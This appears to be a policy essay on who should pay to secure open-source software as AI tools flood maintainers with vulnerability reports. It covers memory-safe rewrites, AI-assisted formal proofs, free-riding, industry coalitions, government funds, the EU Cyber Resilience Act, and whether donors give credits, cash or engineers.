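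Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that the project has one full-time employee, which seems to exclude developers the foundation pays as contractors. The foundation also benefits from the argument that PHP is underfunded, since it asks companies for sponsorship in its posts about the flaws. Still, PHP's resources look small for software that runs most of the web. But the half of systems that may never get a patch point to a different kind of underinvestment, by website owners who haven't updated for years, and a larger PHP team wouldn't fix that.

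The two-year delay also made the patch more dangerous to publish. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that turning the flaws into an attack was at the limit of what people could do, and that AI had made it much easier. In 2024, few attackers could have used the patch to build an attack. By October 2026, people were using AI to write attack tools within hours of the announcement. A flaw that nobody can exploit today may still be worth fixing, particularly if the maintainers already know about it.

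### Removing whole classes of flaw

Rescorla's point about the number of flaws is much weaker if developers can remove every flaw of one kind. Memory-safe languages such as Rust do this for most memory errors by preventing ordinary code from reading or writing outside the memory allocated to it. If OpenSSL's heartbeat code had been written in such a language, the false length would have caused an error instead of a leak.

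Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. Counting all vulnerabilities equally probably understates the benefit, because curl's only high-severity flaw of the year was a memory error, as were the PHP flaws and the OpenSSL flaw in handling encrypted messages.

Suppose a full rewrite costs $1 million and lasts ten years. If the old code would have produced two serious memory flaws a year, the rewrite costs $50,000 per flaw prevented, close to the price of a fix through a typical audit. If it would have produced one every two years, the cost is $200,000 per flaw. The rewrite may also introduce new logic errors into code that had been tested for decades. But it removes flaws that nobody has found yet, without sending maintainers a report about each one or publishing patches that point attackers to them.

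Developers can get much of this benefit without a full rewrite. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, mainly because developers wrote new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. This works because mistakes are concentrated in recent code. A small project with little new code would see less improvement.

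The other approach is to keep the code and prove mathematically that it can't fail in a certain way. This used to be too expensive for all but a few programs. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, which would cost $6 million at the $300,000 salary assumed for Google's staff. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, with proofs that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first.

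A proof covers every input within its limits, including inputs a fuzzer or an auditor would never try. For one library, a proof shows that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do only one thing at a time. A proof like this could have ruled out Heartbleed, which needed only a few bytes of input. It would miss the libxml2 flaw that needs a file larger than two gigabytes, unless the size limit were that high. It would catch PHP's memory flaw only if it also covered running out of memory.

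A proof that a program has no memory errors does not show that it checks passwords correctly, and most of curl's recent vulnerabilities were not memory errors. Someone has to state each property before a model can prove it. The proof also applies only to the version it describes, so a fast-changing project like curl would need to keep updating it.

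## Who should pay for securing shared code

Audits, scans, rewrites and proofs all cost money, and most of the people who benefit from them pay nothing. The PHP Foundation's director says the foundation is under-funded, according to The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). After the October emergency, Constantin reports, the foundation said it wanted the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security. Each of those companies has a reason to let the others pay, because it would benefit from the work either way.

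### Free-riding

Suppose two firms use the same library, and fixing a serious flaw in it costs $44,600, the central estimate for an audit. The fix would save each firm $30,000 in expected damage, so together they would save more than they spent. Each firm can offer to pay or refuse. If both offer, they split the bill, and if only one does, it pays the full amount.

| | B offers to pay | B refuses |
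|---|---|---|
| A offers to pay | A gains $7,700, B gains $7,700 | A loses $14,600, B gains $30,000 |
| A refuses | A gains $30,000, B loses $14,600 | No fix, no gain |

Firm A is better off refusing to pay whatever firm B does, and the same is true for B. So neither pays, and the flaw stays in the code. Economists call this free-riding. It happens because the library's licence gives everyone the repaired version, including firms that refused to pay for it.

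Two firms that together stood to save $60,000 could sign a contract to share the bill. If the same savings were spread across a thousand firms, each would save $60 and owe about $45, which is less than an hour of negotiation would cost. Even withholding a service may not persuade users to pay, as the curl project found during its July pause.

The economist Hal Varian analysed reliability as a shared good in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). He distinguished three cases, in which a system's reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the best single effort or the weakest one.

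Hours that different firms spend testing a shared library add up, so the firm that gains most relative to its cost does all the work and stops too early. Suppose each fix is worth $50,000 to firm A and $30,000 to firm B, and the first three fixes cost $20,000, $40,000 and $70,000. A pays for the first two, which also protect B. The third is worth $80,000 to the two firms together, but neither will pay $70,000 for it alone. Google is roughly in A's position with OSS-Fuzz. It has enough at stake to run the service alone, but no reason to spend as much as all the users together would want.

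Whether a particular flaw is found depends on the best single effort, because only one person needs to find it. Everyone else who finds it sends the maintainers a duplicate report. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

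A product built from a hundred components is closer to the weakest-link case, since an attacker can choose the worst one. Extra money for a well-funded component achieves little. Open-source income is very uneven. Zorz reports that in 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million. These totals cover much more than security, and Apache gets most of its labour free, so they don't measure how well each foundation protects its code.

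### What open source is worth

People who want more funding often cite an estimate by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou. According to The Decoder's *Study*, they calculated that rewriting all widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to develop its own replacement, it would cost $8.8 trillion, and companies would spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

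The larger figure applies only if no company would share or sell its replacement. In practice, a few firms would rewrite the packages and sell them to the rest, so the cost of losing open source probably lies between the two figures. The study also leaves out operating systems, so both figures are too low.

Both figures estimate the value of having the code at all, but a sponsor has to decide whether to pay for one more fix. The figures therefore don't show how much anyone should spend on security. One percent of the lower figure is $41.5 million and one percent of the higher is $88 billion, so the study could be used to justify almost any budget.

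"The Value of Open Source Software" finds that about 3,000 people, or 5% of the developers studied, account for 96% of the $8.8 trillion in value it estimates. This finding is more useful for planning than the total. Paying each of these developers $150,000 a year would cost $450 million, but less new funding is needed because many already have salaries for this work. However, the people who wrote the most valuable code aren't always the ones who answer its security reports.

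### Companies that use the code

Companies that build on open source gain a great deal from fixes and employ people who could help write them. Quintin thinks they should contribute both money and people. One difficulty is that many companies don't know what they depend on. Zorz reports that the vast majority of open-source applications come without a machine-readable list of their components. Even a complete list wouldn't show which components lack money or maintainers. Another difficulty is that a company's payments also help competitors that contribute nothing.

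Industry coalitions address both problems by pooling resources and choosing projects centrally. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, whose founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes a shared team that coordinates fixes and disclosure with maintainers. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort.

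Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each member must supply one to ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its membership level. Twenty members would supply 20 to 200 engineers, worth $6 million to $60 million a year at $300,000 each. At the rates used above, maintainers would need about 49,000 more hours to fix most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, or 27 people working full-time for a year. Even 20 engineers could clear much of that backlog if they learn the code and the maintainers have time to review their patches.

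Akrites could also spare maintainers duplicate reports. Robinson, its chief technology officer, said in August that it had received thousands of reports in its first two months and that about 30% were duplicates. If a maintainer needs an hour to recognise each duplicate, removing them would save about 300 hours per 1,000 reports. Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September.

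Akrites is one of at least five such efforts that companies announced in mid-2026. The others are Athena, led by the security company Chainguard; Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat; an alliance of financial firms; and another led by NVIDIA. If the five groups each remove their own duplicates but don't compare lists, a maintainer could still receive five reports of the same flaw.

Some of these efforts give companies a reason to pay by offering customers or members something extra. Lightwell focuses on the package versions that Red Hat's business customers run. Athena plans to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before the flaws become public, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). If only paying companies get a fix early, companies have less reason to free-ride, but everyone else stays exposed for longer, and each early recipient could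 leak the flaw.

By late June, Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. The patch count includes everything the coalition wrote, so maintainers may have accepted far fewer.

### Governments

A government can avoid free-riding because taxpayers can't opt out. It can also pay for libraries that no company has a commercial reason to look after. Germany does this through the Sovereign Tech Agency, whose fund had €17 million for 2024, or about 20 cents per resident.

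But governments can free-ride too. Germany produces about 4% of the world's economic output. If the benefits of safer code are spread in the same proportions, each euro Germany spends must prevent €25 of damage worldwide for Germans to break even. For the EU, with about 17% of output, the threshold is only about €6. This is a good argument for the EU-wide fund that the agency is piloting, although a larger fund needs more governments to agree on what to pay for.

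Public money can also be slow, as it was for applicants to the German agency when the government had only a provisional budget. A project that needs to pay someone this month may do better with a company grant.

The United States has put coordination first. In July 2026, the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It relies on "existing authorities and resources" (White House, 2026), so the launch brought no new budget for maintainers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the government wants to spread researchers and their AI tools across more software because many researchers are searching the same programs. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform developed at Carnegie Mellon University, and Akrites is building its own system on the same software.

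In Varian's terms, this is a sensible way to organise best-effort work, since a second search for the same flaw adds little. But it doesn't give anyone time to write the fix. Maintainers may also hesitate to report unpatched flaws to a programme that the Department of War helps run, because armed forces use such flaws themselves. The government could ease this concern by committing to pass every report to the maintainers within a few days.

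### AI developers

AI companies and their customers send maintainers many of the vulnerability reports, and attackers can use similar models to find and exploit the same flaws. If those who add to a problem should pay for their part in it, these companies owe maintainers more than ordinary users do.

However, the flaws were in the code before any model found them. A private report with a working demonstration helps maintainers, and charging AI companies for each report would encourage them to search less or withhold what they find. The charge would also fall on the companies that disclose flaws rather than those whose models attackers prefer.

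A contribution based on revenue would avoid this. In May 2026, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and wrote that none of them, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If so, the whole industry raises the threat, and even an AI company that has never reported a flaw should contribute. Collecting the money from developers abroad would be hard, particularly from those that let anyone download their models. The contributions would therefore probably fall short, but the companies that can be reached should still pay.

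Anthropic could quite cheaply pay maintainers for the work its reports create. Even if maintainers fixed most of the flaws it had reported by November, their time would be worth about $7.3 million. The company has already given $139 million on paper, but 97% of that is credits for using its models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) lists $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in credits. The other $100 million is usage credits for Project Glasswing.

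Technology companies also fund some of this work jointly. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million in grants, managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF (Linux Foundation, 2026). Amazon said its contribution to Alpha-Omega was $2.5 million.

| Company | Money | Computing, tools and people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4 million in donations, part of the $12.5 million | $135 million in credits, OSS Scanner, engineers for Akrites |
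| OpenAI | Part of the $12.5 million | Patch the Planet, engineers for Akrites |
| Google | Part of the $12.5 million, rewards for joining OSS-Fuzz | OSS-Fuzz, CodeMender, engineers for Akrites |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Part of the $12.5 million, GitHub's open-source fund | Checked reports from the MDASH pilot, engineers for Akrites |

The table is not enough to rank the companies by generosity. Google has run OSS-Fuzz for ten years, and that program alone may cost it between $2.5 million and $17 million a year. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI supports experts who help maintainers confirm flaws and get fixes accepted. That help may be worth more to a project than a larger amount of computing.

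### Software vendors and the Cyber Resilience Act

A company that sells software chooses its components and can include the cost of securing them in its price. If the law requires every vendor to secure its components, none can undercut the others by not doing so. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach to products with digital elements sold in the EU. It covers software but not web services (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

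The first duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It must also submit a final report within 14 days of the release of a fix or other remedy. Severe security incidents follow the same timetable, except that the final report is due within a month. These duties also cover products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

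The reporting rule will affect few of the flaws that AI scans find, because attackers exploit few of them. Fermigier also notes that a vendor doesn't have to report an exploited flaw in a library if the vendor's product never runs the faulty code. The Act also won't make website owners update PHP, since running a website is not selling a product.

The rules that start in 2027 matter more for maintainers. Vendors will have to choose components carefully, report any flaw they find in one to its maintainers, and share the fix if they have written one. Sharing fixes could save a lot of work. If 100 vendors each spend 20 hours repairing their own copy of a library, they spend 2,000 hours in total. If one vendor spends 20 hours writing a good fix and gives it to the maintainers, and all 100 then spend two hours updating, the total is 220 hours plus the maintainers' review time.

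However, vendors will not have to pay the maintainers for that review. A vendor could meet its obligations by sending more reports and asking volunteers to fill in security questionnaires. Fermigier lists who pays maintainers among the questions still open.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) lets maintainers accept a sponsor's money without taking on a manufacturer's duties. It doesn't treat open-source software as a commercial activity if its makers don't monetise it, and financial support from manufacturers doesn't by itself change that. Nor does accepting donations without intending to make a profit.

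Foundations and companies that give open-source projects sustained support can be classed separately as open-source stewards. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a documented policy that promotes secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities, but they face no fines. Small manufacturers don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still meet the other obligations.

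The rules are less clear for a company that sells one edition of a program and gives another away. Fermigier points out that the English text bars any manufacturer from being a steward, while the French text bars only the manufacturer of the product in question. In July 2026, the Commission published guidance that lets a company be both a manufacturer and a steward, even for two editions of the same program. The guidance isn't binding, so a company deciding how much to invest in its free edition can't be sure the lighter rules will last.

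### Maintainers

Maintainers currently do much of the security work without pay. There is a case for leaving some of it with them, because they know the code and can often check a report faster than a hired specialist. Some also prefer to work without a sponsor's deadlines, since a grant can make a hobby feel like a second job.

But the workload has grown since most of them volunteered. OpenSSL's developers told Poireault in August 2026 that they were getting roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. If each took 6.8 hours, the middle estimate for curl, the annual cost would have risen from $73,000 to $571,000. Simple enquiries take less time, so the true increase is probably smaller. OpenSSL also has paid staff, while the maintainers of many smaller libraries have nobody to share the work with.

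Volunteers don't owe users the time this work takes. Open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty, and a maintainer can close the inbox for a month, as curl's did, or leave. If the maintainer leaves, users have to find someone new, who may need months to learn the code. Paying an experienced maintainer to stay is usually cheaper for users, but each can leave the payment to others, so probably nobody will offer until the maintainer has gone.

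### Credits, cash and staff

The form of a gift affects what it achieves as much as its size does. Suppose a donor has $20,000 for the library in the invented example, where three serious flaws remain unfixed after one scan. The donor can pay for a second scan, pay the maintainers at $100 an hour, or lend them an engineer who costs $300,000 a year. The $20,000 would buy about 120 hours of the engineer's time.

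| Gift worth $20,000 | How the project uses it | Additional serious fixes | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | A second scan with ten new candidates | 2 | $22,000 |
| Cash | 60 hours of maintainers' time on the three flaws, with $14,000 left | 3 | $0 |
| An engineer | 60 hours drafting the three fixes, with 60 hours left | 3 | $2,400 |

The cost to others in the first row covers checking the new candidates and fixing the flaws. In the third row, it covers the eight hours maintainers spend reviewing, testing and releasing each of the engineer's patches. Cash and staff do better than a scan here because somebody has already paid to find the flaws. For a project that has dealt with all its reports, a scan might well be the best use of the money.

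The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) also argues that credits from Anthropic's $35 million fund help projects that already have people to use them. The fund could add to the shortage if its recipients spent everything on searching. At current prices, $35 million would pay for about 5,500 searches like the one of OpenBSD. If each search produced 24 to 48 findings, having specialists check them all would cost $160 million to $315 million.

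Anthropic seems to have anticipated this, since the fund will cover more than searching. It will support patches for known flaws in popular projects, automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of flaw. Patches are probably the best immediate use of the fund, if most drafts are good enough to save maintainers time.

Giving $1 million in credits also costs an AI company less than giving $1 million in cash, because the company only has to supply the computing. The value of credits to the recipient depends on the model's price. After Anthropic's price cuts in 2026, the same credits buy about three times as many tokens from its best security model.

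Cash can't immediately create more people who know the code, as OpenSSL's backlog of signed contracts showed in 2014. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the $12.5 million in grants, Kroah-Hartman warned that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He thought OpenSSF had the people and resources to help maintainers sort their reports. Donors can get more from their cash by paying part-time maintainers to work more hours, which is faster than training new ones.

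### Dependence on one supplier

A project that organises its security work around one company's free scanner will find it hard to give up, and may not be able to afford it if the company starts charging. The company could also restrict access. According to The Next Web, Europe got access to Mythos only after a standoff.

Using more than one supplier also makes technical sense, because if every project used the same donated model, they might all miss flaws that another tool would find. AISLE's tool found such flaws in curl.

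Donors can reduce this dependence at little cost by letting recipients spend the money with any supplier and making sure the project keeps the tests, threat models and demonstrations that a scan produces. Akrites plans to release its platform as open source, so others could keep using it even if the coalition broke up. Projects should also be free to refuse a gift. If a maintainer has to accept a thousand reports to get a grant, the grant may not cover the work of handling them.

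### After the crisis

Donations tend to follow disasters and then level off, as they did for the Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed. In 2022, after a severe flaw was found in the logging library Log4j, six companies pledged over $30 million to a new plan, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released*. An informal OpenSSF poll of its supporters suggested that they already spent over $110 million and employed nearly 100 full-time staff on open-source security. That is more than $1 million per employee, so either most of the money went to things other than their salaries or the poll was very rough.

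The amounts that reach projects are smaller. Alpha-Omega began in 2022 and had made just over $20 million in grants by March 2026, or roughly $5 million a year. That money is useful, but it would employ only about 33 people at $150,000 each.

A donor that wants its support to last can create an endowment and spend only the investment income. At a return of 4% a year, $12.5 million would pay for three maintainers at $150,000 each, more or less permanently. Spending all of it over two years would pay for about 42 people. Spending it quickly is probably better now, because thousands of reported flaws are waiting to be fixed, but many of those 42 people would need another source of income in 2028. It would make sense to combine temporary staff for the backlog with a smaller permanent fund for the libraries that most other software depends on.

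Government programmes have the same weakness. Gold Eagle relies on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. When the programme began, Congress had extended that law only until the end of September 2026, and the administration was asking for another ten years. Companies are unlikely to hire people for a long programme if its legal basis might expire within months.

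### Funding triage with every scan

Anyone who pays for a large scan should also pay for the work it creates, which would prevent the worst imbalance. In the invented example, each dollar of scanning led to $2.40 of checking and $2.10 of fixing. A foundation with $110,000 would therefore spend $20,000 on the scan and $90,000 on people to check and fix what it finds.

A fixed ratio would soon be out of date. If the price of the scan fell by two-thirds, as Anthropic's prices did, the same findings would need about $14 of human work for each dollar of scanning. Basing the payment on the number of reports would be better. At four hours per report and $100 an hour, a company would pay maintainers $400 to assess each one, or about $2 million for Anthropic's 5,087 reports. Fixing the flaws would cost extra.

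This rule is close to the charge per report that could discourage disclosure, so it could apply only to companies that send reports in bulk. A student who finds a flaw by chance shouldn't have to pay to report it. Donors could make the rule a condition of their credits. Payment shouldn't depend on whether a report is valid, because maintainers would then have a financial reason to accept trivial ones.

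A regular payment would avoid most of these problems. For a project like curl, handling one report a day would cost $248,000 a year, according to the middle estimate. Several companies could share that cost and agree on a maximum number of reports, with an exception for serious flaws. A company that wanted to send ten times as many would have to pay more, write more of the fixes itself or hold back the minor reports.
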